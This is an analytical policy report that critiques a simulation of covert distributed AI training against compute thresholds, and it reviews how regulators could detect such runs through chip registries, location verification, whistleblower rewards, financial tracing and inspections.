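The $3.8 billion run has quality-adjusted compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This equals the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and is about a third of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Rahman gives for GPT-5, released in 2025. By Epoch AI's comparison, the largest models, such as Grok 4, took about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised runs of 2025, or roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The simulated run reaches about 4% of that. Epoch AI also estimates that one leading data centre could perform 3 × 10^20 training operations per second at the end of 2025. At that speed,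 it would match the two-year, 4,706-site run in about 19 hours.

Quality-adjusted compute may understate what the developer gets. Rahman notes that companies overtrain models on purpose because smaller models cost less to run. They can also let a finished model do more computing for each answer, which partly makes up for less training. He therefore calls the measure too pessimistic for modestly overtrained models. That seems fair for the 10^25 run, which uses seven times as much text as the best balance would require, but it is harder to apply to the 10^26 run, which uses 51 times as much. Even without a deduction for overtraining, the larger run would count as 10^26 FLOP, which is more than GPT-5's training compute but only a fifth of Grok 4's.

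Training methods have also improved since GPT-4. Both Rahman and the draft agreement cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what took about 27 times as much compute when GPT-4 was trained. The simulated model would then be much better than GPT-4, but the leading companies use the improved methods too, so this doesn't close the gap to the current frontier.

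In the table of costs, going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by about 124 but raises quality-adjusted compute only by a factor of 3.3, from 6.4 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. The gain is small because the model hardly grows, from 160 billion parameters to 180 billion, so nearly all the additional compute goes into training on more text.

A developer could get a better model than these figures suggest, because Rahman searched for the cheapest way to reach a given amount of local-equivalent compute, not the best model for the money. A developer who cared about quality would choose a larger model and accept other losses, as in the run at 10 Mbps. That run's quality-adjusted compute is 95% of its local-equivalent compute, compared with 21% for the run at 10^26. A search for the best quality at each price would be more useful to a regulator.

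A run doesn't have to match the frontier to violate MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop training at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI deliberately set that limit below the compute of some models that already existed in 2025, because it expected better methods to make smaller runs more dangerous. Even after every deduction, the 34-site run uses more than six times the limit. That is a serious violation if the limit is in the right place, but the simulation gives much less reason for alarm if only models well beyond today's frontier are dangerous.

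### Two years of training

The limit of 740 days comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting. While chips, methods and budgets improve, a developer who begins a very long run may fall behind someone who starts later with better equipment. Epoch AI published a model of this effect in 2022, and Rahman uses its formula

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm.

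At present, hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, software threefold and spending 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. Under MIRI's agreement, Rahman assumes annual growth of only 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. The logarithms then add up to 0.49, so the longest sensible run is 2.03 years, or 740 days.

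The second result depends mostly on the guess about software. The agreement would restrict research so that the methods stop improving, and if it succeeded completely, the same formula would give a limit of more than 11 years. If software kept improving threefold a year despite the agreement, the limit would be about ten months. The formula also assumes that the developer is competing with others who might start later. Someone who wants a prohibited model for its own sake could train for longer, although a longer run gives investigators more time to find it.

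Rahman applies the 740 days to all three thresholds, but the slower growth would follow only from an agreement like MIRI's. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 are in force while the industry is growing quickly, so the four and a half months would be the better limit for them. In that time, the 34 sites would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold.

He also argues that shorter runs wouldn't change the conclusion, because the configurations he analysed would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins" even in six months. For the cheapest ones this is wrong. In six months the chips perform about a quarter as many operations as in 740 days:

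| Target | Operations in 740 days | Operations in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

All three runs miss their targets, even when every operation counts in full. They fall further short when measured in local-equivalent compute. On that measure, the 625-site run, which cost $441 million, would narrowly miss 10^25 if its efficiency stayed the same. A developer who wanted to finish sooner could buy more sites, but their efficiency would fall as the number of replicas grew. Reaching 10^24 would still be cheap, but larger runs would cost many times the published figures.

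### Text and repairs

Rahman names three assumptions that favour the developer, including the generous time limit and a supply of good text large enough to train on without repeating any. He writes that the largest runs would need "tens of trillions" of unique tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web.

His own figures imply a much larger number. The 10^26 run performs 2.54 × 10^26 operations on a model with 180 billion parameters, so the text comes to

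2.54 × 10^26 / (6 × 180 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens.

The run would need 235 trillion tokens, about 16 times the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The developer would have to find that much more text or use the same text about 16 times. Rahman expects repetition to reduce quality moderately, but that judgement refers to a shortage of tens of trillions of tokens, so the 2.1 × 10^25 estimate for quality looks optimistic for this run. The problem is much smaller for the 10^25 run, which needs about 28 trillion tokens, and it disappears for the 10^24 run, which needs about three trillion.

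The remaining assumption is that every site finishes its work at the same time and nothing breaks. Rahman thinks delays and failures would have little effect on training, because researchers have shown how to continue when some replicas are late or missing. He cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours.

At that rate, a network of 34 sites with 544 chips would have a failure about every four days. A network of 4,706 sites with about 75,000 chips would have about 36 a day, and almost 27,000 over the whole run. Training might continue without the broken chips, and a restart might fix many of them, but technicians would have to visit sites to fix the rest. The simulator doesn't include the cost of this work, which would be minor for a few dozen sites. Thousands of sites would require a dedicated maintenance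 organisation.

### Stretching small experiments

Almost all the losses in the simulator come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman acknowledges that he extrapolates these results 10- to 300-fold in model size and up to 250-fold in the number of replicas. But the models in his tables are at most about 20 times the size of the largest one tested, so extrapolating the number of replicas is the greater concern. The work on scaling laws found that formulas that agree for eight replicas can differ greatly for thousands.

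Rahman believes that his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic. A comparison with Epoch AI's rule partly confirms this. Under that rule, every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute required by 1.5. For 625 sites, this gives a factor of 1.5^3.1 ≈ 3.5, so about 28% of the compute remains useful. The table applies the rule to other numbers of sites, treating each site as one replica.

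| Sites | Efficiency in Rahman's simulation | Efficiency under Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 68% |
| 34 | 37% | 50% |
| 101 | 26% | 41% |
| 625 | 15% | 28% |
| 4,706 | 39% | 19% |

For up to 625 sites, Rahman's estimates of efficiency are lower than those from Epoch AI's rule, by almost half at 625 sites. If Epoch AI's rule is closer to the truth, covert training at this size would be easier than he estimates. The two sets of estimates are better evidence of how uncertain the efficiency is than of its true value.

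For 4,706 sites the order is reversed, and Rahman's efficiency is twice what Epoch AI's rule gives. His replicas exchange updates far more often in that run, and the rule doesn't account for how often they do so. More frequent exchange reduces divergence in small experiments, so a higher value is plausible, but nobody has tested this with thousands of replicas. If the rule were right, the $3.8 billion run would have a local-equivalent compute of about 5 × 10^25, half its target. The result that depends most on extrapolation therefore lacks the pessimism Rahman claims for his model.

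Pipelines add to this uncertainty. If replicas spanned eight sites and compression harmed the intermediate results as much as his cautious estimates suggest, η_act would be 0.56. For a network of 2,000 sites, this would put quality-adjusted compute 49% below his best guess. The runs in his table split each replica between only two sites, so they would lose less.

Rahman also assumes that divergence does less harm in larger models. The experiments showed this clearly up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion. He relies on the trend continuing to models more than ten times larger. If it stopped, even his 10^25 run would probably need more sites.

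The formula behind χ is also extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it, which had up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman notes that the error could go in either direction, but argues that it doesn't affect the costs or the number of sites, because they depend on local-equivalent compute. This is only partly convincing, because the experiments on divergence measured loss, so obtaining η_rep also requires converting differences in loss into compute. A mistake in that conversion would change how many sites the developer needs.

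Whether a developer could perform 10^24 or 10^25 operations on unregistered chips depends on having the chips and keeping them busy. It has little to do with η or χ, since the thresholds count every operation. How capable the model would be depends entirely on the extrapolated factors. Rahman considers it robust that distributed training can cross the thresholds and expects large uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. The claim about crossing the thresholds holds up well for MIRI's limit and reasonably well for the EU's. But the uncertainty about model quality begins far below 10^26 FLOP, as soon as there are more than about 16 replicas.

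### The check against Covenant-72B

Covenant AI published its results after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, so he could compare it with a real run. He reports that the chips in the run spent 94.5% of the time computing, as the simulator would predict, and that participants compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. He raised the simulator's compression setting from 16-fold to 150-fold and concluded that the run had confirmed the simulator at 72 billion parameters.

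The check is useful for compression and communication. The first version was too cautious about how far participants could shrink their updates, which is some evidence that Rahman's assumptions tend to be pessimistic. The 94.5% figure is less certain, because Covenant AI's figures for its connections are slightly inconsistent. After Rahman adjusted the setting to match the run, the agreement between the simulation and the run was no longer an independent test.

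The run provides much less evidence about divergence, the largest loss in the simulator. Rahman cites the fact that Covenant-72B matched Llama-2-70B with far fewer tokens, but Covenant-72B also had better training data. Epoch AI's rule implies that, with 20 replicas, the run used about 1.8 times as much compute as it would otherwise have needed. The difference in data could hide a loss of that size, so the comparison can't show whether the simulator's value for 20 replicas is right. Checking this would require training a second model on the same text in one data centre. The run also used only about half the compute of the smallest target in Rahman's table of costs and a two-hundredth of the largest.

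### How far others have examined the study

MIRI published the study as a preprint on 28 May 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists it as a 2026 workshop paper, in the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does, so the reviewers may not have checked the calculations in detail.

Rahman has released the program, its documentation and a website where users can change the assumptions and choose optimistic, expected or conservative values. Others could therefore test most of the objections above. There appears to be no published criticism of the study so far, and no independent attempt to reproduce its results.

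Rahman's connection with MIRI gives reasons both to trust his finding and to question it. He found a weakness in his own organisation's proposal, and Aaron Scher, the agreement's first author, gave him extensive feedback. But MIRI also favours strict limits on AI development, and a finding that small groups of chips are dangerous supports stricter ones. The works that build on the study also come from people connected to MIRI. Scher supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project, and Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window* (2026), is a member of the same MIRI team. Barnett draws on Rahman's results when he discusses how distributed training could undermine a limit on training. However, he thinks dangerous models could be trained across permitted clusters only with further technical progress, whereas Rahman concludes that existing methods are enough.

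## Whether monitors could find chips spread over many sites

Rahman's simulation calculates costs on the assumption that nobody discovers the covert run. Whether that is realistic depends on what a monitor can look for. A small site lacks the conspicuous buildings and power supply of a large data centre, but somebody still had to make, sell, pay for and install its chips, and each of these steps can leave evidence.

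### How visibility falls with size

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that uses more power gives off more heat and needs more cooling equipment, both of which satellites detect. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures work out at about one kilowatt per chip. The table applies this figure to the sizes that MIRI's drafters considered.

| Chips at one site | Approximate power | Drafters' view of finding it |
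|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | unclear |
| below 100 | less than 100 kilowatts | may be quite difficult |

The last column gives the drafters' opinions, which they haven't tested in trials. A site at their registration limit of 16 chips would use about 16 kilowatts, as much as 13 average households by the comparison Kryś and colleagues use. Rahman expects that authorities won't be able to detect such sites from their heat or electricity use.

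However, splitting up a cluster doesn't always make it much harder to find. The 34-site run in Rahman's simulation uses 544 chips. In a single building they would need about half a megawatt, and the drafters already doubt that monitors could find a site of that size. For this run, the main advantage of splitting is legal, because each site stays below the registration limit. The 4,706-site run uses about 75,000 chips, which would be easy to find if they were all in one place. Only runs approaching that size become much harder to find when the developer spreads them out.

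### Registries and sales records

A chip registry records who owns each chip from the factory until somebody scraps it. Owners report purchases, transfers and disposals, and the authority compares their reports with manufacturers' sales records. If a manufacturer has sold 10,000 chips and owners have declared 9,400, investigators know that 600 are unaccounted for, even if they don't know where those chips are.

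Rahman considers registries especially effective against distributed training, because a developer who loses efficiency by splitting a run has to buy more chips. But a registry's effectiveness also depends on how many chips it misses. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so a registry that accounted for 99% of them would still miss 157,000. The 4,706-site run would need almost half of those, while the 34-site run would need about one in 300. A good but imperfect registry could therefore obstruct the largest runs and hardly affect the smaller ones.

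Large quantities of chips disappear from official channels. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Mike Rounds' office, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. Each network therefore handled over three times the hardware cost of the 34-site run. Rounds was promoting his own bill against smuggling, but even one such network would have handled enough chips for a run of that size.

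No general chip registry existed in December 2026. To create one, a government would need a law requiring owners to report their chips and a way to trace chips already sold. An international registry would also require states to share their records and let others check them. In its draft, MIRI asks governments only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent. It expects few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the clusters, although a full register of individual chips could also replace rules about clusters.

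### Checking where a chip is

A registry depends on owners telling the truth about where their chips are. Location verification would check their claims by measuring how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip sends it back signed with a secret key. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, since no signal travels faster than light.

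Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending it a message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. But network equipment adds delays, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The method can often show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

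An export-control officer usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. Rahman argues that authorities could also use location reports to find the sites of a distributed run. They would then need a registered address for each chip as well. Even so, a chip at its declared address would pass the test while training a prohibited model with chips elsewhere. The method is more useful for noticing missing chips. Rahman points out that if many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong.

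Nvidia already offers a commercial system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that collects data on a customer's servers and sends it to Nvidia. It works with Nvidia's three latest generations of chips, and on the newest two it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses signal delay as one indication of location.

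On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install the program if they were outside the United States. The program then covered more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock. Nvidia gave no timetable and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The requirement applies only to cloud companies, so someone who buys two servers for an office doesn't have to install anything.

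More secure versions would need new chips or new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Rahman warns that manufacturers can't add them to many existing chips, which will remain in use for years. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a competent state.

Rahman discusses two other possible uses of such hardware. One is to require a licence that the authority must renew regularly for the chip to keep working, which would affect a chip wherever it was. The other is to let chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. He says this would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but that is doubtful because DiLoCo's advantage is that it works at low speeds.

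### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could require location checks or accept periodic audits of the buyer's premises instead. Under a separate rule, companies would have to report chips whose location they couldn't confirm and any evidence of tampering.

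In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later weakens the industry's objection, at least for software that cooperative customers install.

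In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had yet to vote on this one. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) had reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the chip measures but was discussing them with lawmakers.

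If the Act passed in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. They would apply to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so they would not affect a covert developer who bought and used chips in the United States. The committee's version would also allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that keeping these records should be compulsory, because they could later help to verify a treaty. They would be the closest thing to a chip registry in American law, though they would omit chips that never left the country.

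### Rewards for whistleblowers

Even the smallest site needs people to order, install and repair its servers. A reward programme encourages these people to report what they know. It works for chips already in use and requires no new technology, but it needs a law that funds the rewards and protects informants from retaliation.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create such a programme at BIS, the export-control agency, modelled on the one run by the SEC, the American financial regulator. Informants would receive 10 to 30% of the fines BIS collected because of their information, so a $20 million fine would earn an informant $2 million to $6 million. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The fines would also pay for running the programme.

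The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 20 May 2026, as the bill history in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. But the full House doesn't appear to have voted on either bill by early December, and Eastland doesn't list the bill among the three chip measures in the defence package. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

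National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme that can already reward some informants who report export violations. The new bill would create a programme dedicated to export controls, but it too would cover only violations of those controls. A technician who discovered a covert training run on legally purchased chips could not claim a reward under it.

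Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training. The rewards would depend on the fines, which California's SB 53 caps at $1 million. An informant would therefore get at most $300,000 for exposing a violation, even if the developer had spent hundreds of millions on hardware. That might not be enough to persuade someone to risk their career.

The House bill would pay rewards to foreign citizens as well as Americans, according to the Office of Representative Kean. But rewards are much less likely to work if a foreign government runs the project, because the United States can't protect an employee from retaliation by that government.

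### Following the money

Investigators can also look for the chip purchases. Rahman compares this with the search for people who split bank deposits, where the pattern of deposits reveals them even though each one looks ordinary. An authority could similarly examine the accounts of an organisation it suspected of buying chips for undeclared sites.

He thinks purchases on the scale of his simulation are "easily detectable" when private companies make them in market economies. This is plausible for the 625-site run, which needs $441 million of hardware, and for the larger runs, which cost billions. It is much less plausible for the two-site run, because a university or medium-sized company might spend $1.6 million on computers without attracting attention.

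Bank investigators can find suspicious patterns because banks have to identify their customers and report certain transactions. To search chip purchases in the same way, an authority would need similar information from manufacturers, distributors and resellers, and from other governments when purchases cross borders.

Even when investigators have a suspect, they can take years. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in 2024 because it suspected the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 and that Commerce placed Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November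 2026.

By then, roughly two years had passed, about as long as Rahman allows for an entire training run. The comparison is rough, because Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and lawmakers have criticised how officials handled the case. But it suggests that financial evidence may sometimes arrive too late to stop a run.

### What inspectors could learn from arms control

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities under the New START treaty as a precedent. The treaty allowed at most 18 a year, and the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so Rahman is wrong to say that they took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. They still show that rival powers can agree to admit each other's inspectors to sensitive places.

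Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared their bases and weapons, and inspectors checked whether the declarations were correct. There were only a few dozen bases, so 18 visits a year covered a good share of them. Nobody would declare the small sites in a covert training network, so investigators would first have to find them.

If inspectors narrowed their search to 1,000 premises, including all 34 sites of a covert network, and visited 18 premises at random, they would have about a 47% chance of visiting at least one of the sites. For a two-site network, the chance would be less than 4%. Random visits are therefore a poor way to search for small networks, and inspectors would depend on informants, sales records or intelligence to decide where to look.

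Nuclear inspectors can check the number of missiles they find against a declared total, but finding 16 chips would not prove a violation under MIRI's draft. Rahman is optimistic that one site can provide evidence about the rest of the network. He recommends coordinated inspections of the suspected sites, because a training run could continue after losing a few of them.

As of December 2026, no agreement in force lets states inspect one another's AI chips. Nvidia says it will check some customers' premises after delivery, and BIS inspects exported chips. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for mentioning only "periodic" audits, since nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. Inspectors would need powers of entry under national law to look for private developers, and a government's consent to look for its secret projects.

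Arms-control negotiators have sometimes left out of treaties what they couldn't verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries found them hard to detect. MIRI's draft, by contrast, covers covert distributed training even though it is hard to detect.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them and how much they would burden people who aren't training models covertly.

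| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Bandwidth caps | high | low | extreme | no |
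| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |

These ratings are one author's judgement. He doesn't say what probability of detection counts as "high", and nobody has tested the measures against a covert training network. He discusses financial investigation but doesn't rate it.

Rahman rejects bandwidth caps because a limit low enough to hinder training would also slow everyone else's internet connection. He rates traffic monitoring poorly because most internet traffic is encrypted and monitors can tell little about what a computer is doing from the volume of traffic alone.

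Registries with location verification have a high rating, but no such system exists yet. The rating depends on most chips being able to report their location, which could take many years unless governments retire the older ones. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, so their rating is a better guide to what a government could achieve now.

The lower ratings against states seem reasonable, because a private developer has to deal with sellers, banks and employees who are subject to the law. A government running a secret project controls the police and can refuse to cooperate with foreign investigators. Rahman writes that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but he expects a combination of measures to make it possible to monitor one again.

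### Whether more sites mean more exposure

Rahman argues that a distributed run is easier to expose because it needs more people, purchases and premises than a single data centre. He says that the exposure grows in proportion to the number of sites. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of exposure each year, the chance that somebody exposes at least one of them during a two-year run is

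1 − (1 − p)^(2n).

The table uses two invented values of p, because nobody knows the real one.

| Sites | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 34 | 7% | 50% |
| 625 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 4,706 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A project spread over thousands of sites would almost certainly be exposed, even if the risk at each site were very low. A project with two sites is unlikely to be exposed at either of the assumed risks per site, but with 34 sites the result depends entirely on which risk is assumed.

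Training faster wouldn't necessarily help the developer avoid detection. A run that takes one year instead of two needs at least twice as many sites, so the time during which somebody could notice a site, added up across all sites, stays the same or increases. The faster run also involves more purchases and installations.

However, the calculation may exaggerate the disadvantage of splitting. It gives every site the same chance of exposure, but a site with 16 chips needs fewer workers and smaller deliveries than one with 544. If staffing and spending depend mainly on the number of chips, dividing the same chips among 34 sites won't increase them 34-fold, though it will multiply the number of premises, internet contracts and repair visits.

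Investigators who found one site would also have to connect it to the others. An informant inside a single large data centre might know about the whole project and could point to an unregistered cluster that is illegal in itself, whereas a technician at a small site might know only that a customer has 16 chips, which is allowed. The percentages in the table are therefore chances of getting a first lead, and the chance of stopping the run is lower.

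Rahman's argument is convincing for networks of many hundreds or thousands of sites, where investigators would probably get several leads and could compare them. It is much less convincing at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, because one or two sites can reach that limit. A monitor would then have to notice a couple of ordinary-looking purchases or hear from one of the few people involved.

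## The arguments for and against the exclusion

If monitors can't reliably find networks of small sites, governments could leave slowly connected chips out of the rules and concentrate on large data centres. Most people whose arguments bear on that choice were writing about compute monitoring or decentralised training in general, so their reasons don't always support the exclusion itself.

### Sparing people who pose no threat

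The most practical reason for the exclusion is that it limits paperwork. If 1% of the world's AI chips, about 157,000 H100-equivalents, were in groups of ten, a register that covered them would need 15,700 entries, whereas BIS expected at most 15 companies to report under its proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI in December 2024 that a government can fairly easily keep track of cloud customers with 5,000 chips, but that people with only 100 are far harder to follow. He was warning that distributed training would let those people train models too.

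A low limit would probably hurt universities, among others. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, notes in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that most universities have at best a few hundred chips for all their researchers. Universities would gain a lot from pooling their chips.

A size limit already protects most small owners, whatever their connection. A university's few hundred chips would probably have fast links inside the building, so an exemption for slow links wouldn't cover them. The exemption would mainly help volunteers who join a network and universities that combine their chips over the internet. From outside, those groups look very much like a covert developer's network, and a monitor can't use connection speed to exempt them without also exempting the developer.

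### Rules that nobody can enforce

Ball also expects that governments trying to control AI will drive much of its development "into the dark", as happened in the war on drugs, and end up with less control than before. A ban on training over slow links could have that effect on volunteer projects. Covenant AI and Pluralis now announce their runs and publish the results, so anyone can look up the size of their models. If they went into hiding, monitors would lose that information. The comparison with drugs is only a warning, however, and Ball offers no evidence on how AI developers would react.

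MIRI concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable" but still wants the prohibition. In its view, states are more likely to adopt an agreement that has no loopholes and that all parties trust. *The Closing Window* explains that trust is difficult because even an honest state has to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding a significant number of chips. A published exemption would make this harder, because no state could easily show that its exempt chips weren't working together.

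Governments can also leave small groups of chips unregistered but still prohibit them from training together, as MIRI's draft does. Informants can then report violations, and the authorities can act if they discover a network. The worry about unenforceable rules is therefore a better reason to exempt small groups from registration than to let them train together.

MIRI's blog post expresses more confidence in enforcement than Rahman's later results justify. It says a covert network would be highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. In Rahman's study, two sites were enough for 10^24 FLOP, and 34 were enough for 10^25 FLOP.

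### Watching a dozen companies

Governments may not need to find small sites if they can watch the companies that own most of the chips. In Transformer's 2025 news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralised training overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train the most advanced models, even if training is spread across several sites, and a government could count the chips these companies buy wherever they install them.

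Cloud companies also record how much computing and network traffic each customer uses. If they shared these records, they could notice a customer who had split one training run among several companies. According to the article, connecting secret data centres would also require large, conspicuous fibre-optic construction projects.

The point about fibre now looks weak. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. But Jaime Sevilla, who reviewed the newer methods for Epoch AI in December 2025, concluded that training at that scale over the internet was probably feasible. He thought obtaining enough chips would be harder.

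For the largest runs, that problem still supports Heim and Pilz's argument, because few organisations could afford the hardware. It doesn't support their argument for a run at MIRI's limit, because a great many organisations could afford Rahman's figure of $1.6 million, and a government that watched only a dozen companies would miss them.

Heim and Pilz also give no reason to exempt slow links. A government that knows how many chips a company has bought can count the slowly connected ones with no extra effort. Their argument supports monitoring owners instead of clusters, and connection speed is irrelevant to that kind of monitoring.

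The article also cautions that if companies come to rely more on reinforcement learning, they may have less need for large sites and dedicated fibre, as INTELLECT-2 suggests. Erdil told Transformer that researchers still understood this kind of training less well.

### How long a lag gives protection

Public networks are far behind the leading companies, and the start-ups that organise them have much less money. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups had raised around $145 million in total, about 4% of the hardware cost of the largest run in Rahman's table. The researchers expect the big companies to stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any method that works better than their own.

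Kryś and colleagues say that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and people can develop adequate defences. They recommend judging the danger by "marginal risk", meaning the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Covenant-72B adds very little by this test, since it roughly matches a model that Meta released in 2023. That could change if companies stopped publishing their models, because volunteer networks might then become an important source of unrestricted ones.

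Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, which took 38 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. A developer who secretly spent 10^24 FLOP using 2024 methods would get a worse model. The run would be worthwhile only once better methods let the developer do more with the same compute.

Methods are improving quickly, but estimates of the rate differ widely. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Rahman assumes 1.5-fold if an agreement like MIRI's restricts research. The table shows how long after each model was trained a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP. It uses training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

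| Yearly fall in compute needed | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 60-fold | 9 months | 18 months |

A lag behind the frontier gives only temporary protection, because a dangerous level of ability remains dangerous after the leading companies have moved beyond it, and smaller networks eventually reach it. Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, thinks that monitoring compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

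Sevilla doesn't expect decentralised networks to fall very far behind, because both methods and hardware are becoming more efficient. He concludes in his review for Epoch AI that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres, a government can't regulate models small enough for a decentralised network to train.

The largest public decentralised run used about half as much compute as MIRI's threshold for training runs, a twentieth of the EU's and a two-hundredth of California's. If decentralised runs grew only fivefold a year, as the largest centralised ones have, they would pass the EU's threshold in about two years and California's in a little over three. The runs of 2026 grew more slowly than that. Registering chips with slow connections would let monitors cover more of these models, but only if they could find the chips.

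### Shared control and the missing off switch

Alexander Long of Pluralis wants decentralised training to succeed, not just to be left alone. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes the goal as an open, uncensored and publicly owned competitor to the "emerging oligopoly" of AI companies. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) contains his main argument that such networks would also be safer.

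Long worries about a few companies deciding what billions of people learn. If schools everywhere used AI tutors running on a handful of models, the owners of those models would shape how students thought about politics and economics, including whether oligopolies are bad. Smaller countries would have to use models from abroad, under rules their citizens never chose. In a decentralised network, people and governments could contribute chips in return for part-ownership and a say in the design. Long also expects companies to race less, because they would have to cooperate to train the largest models.

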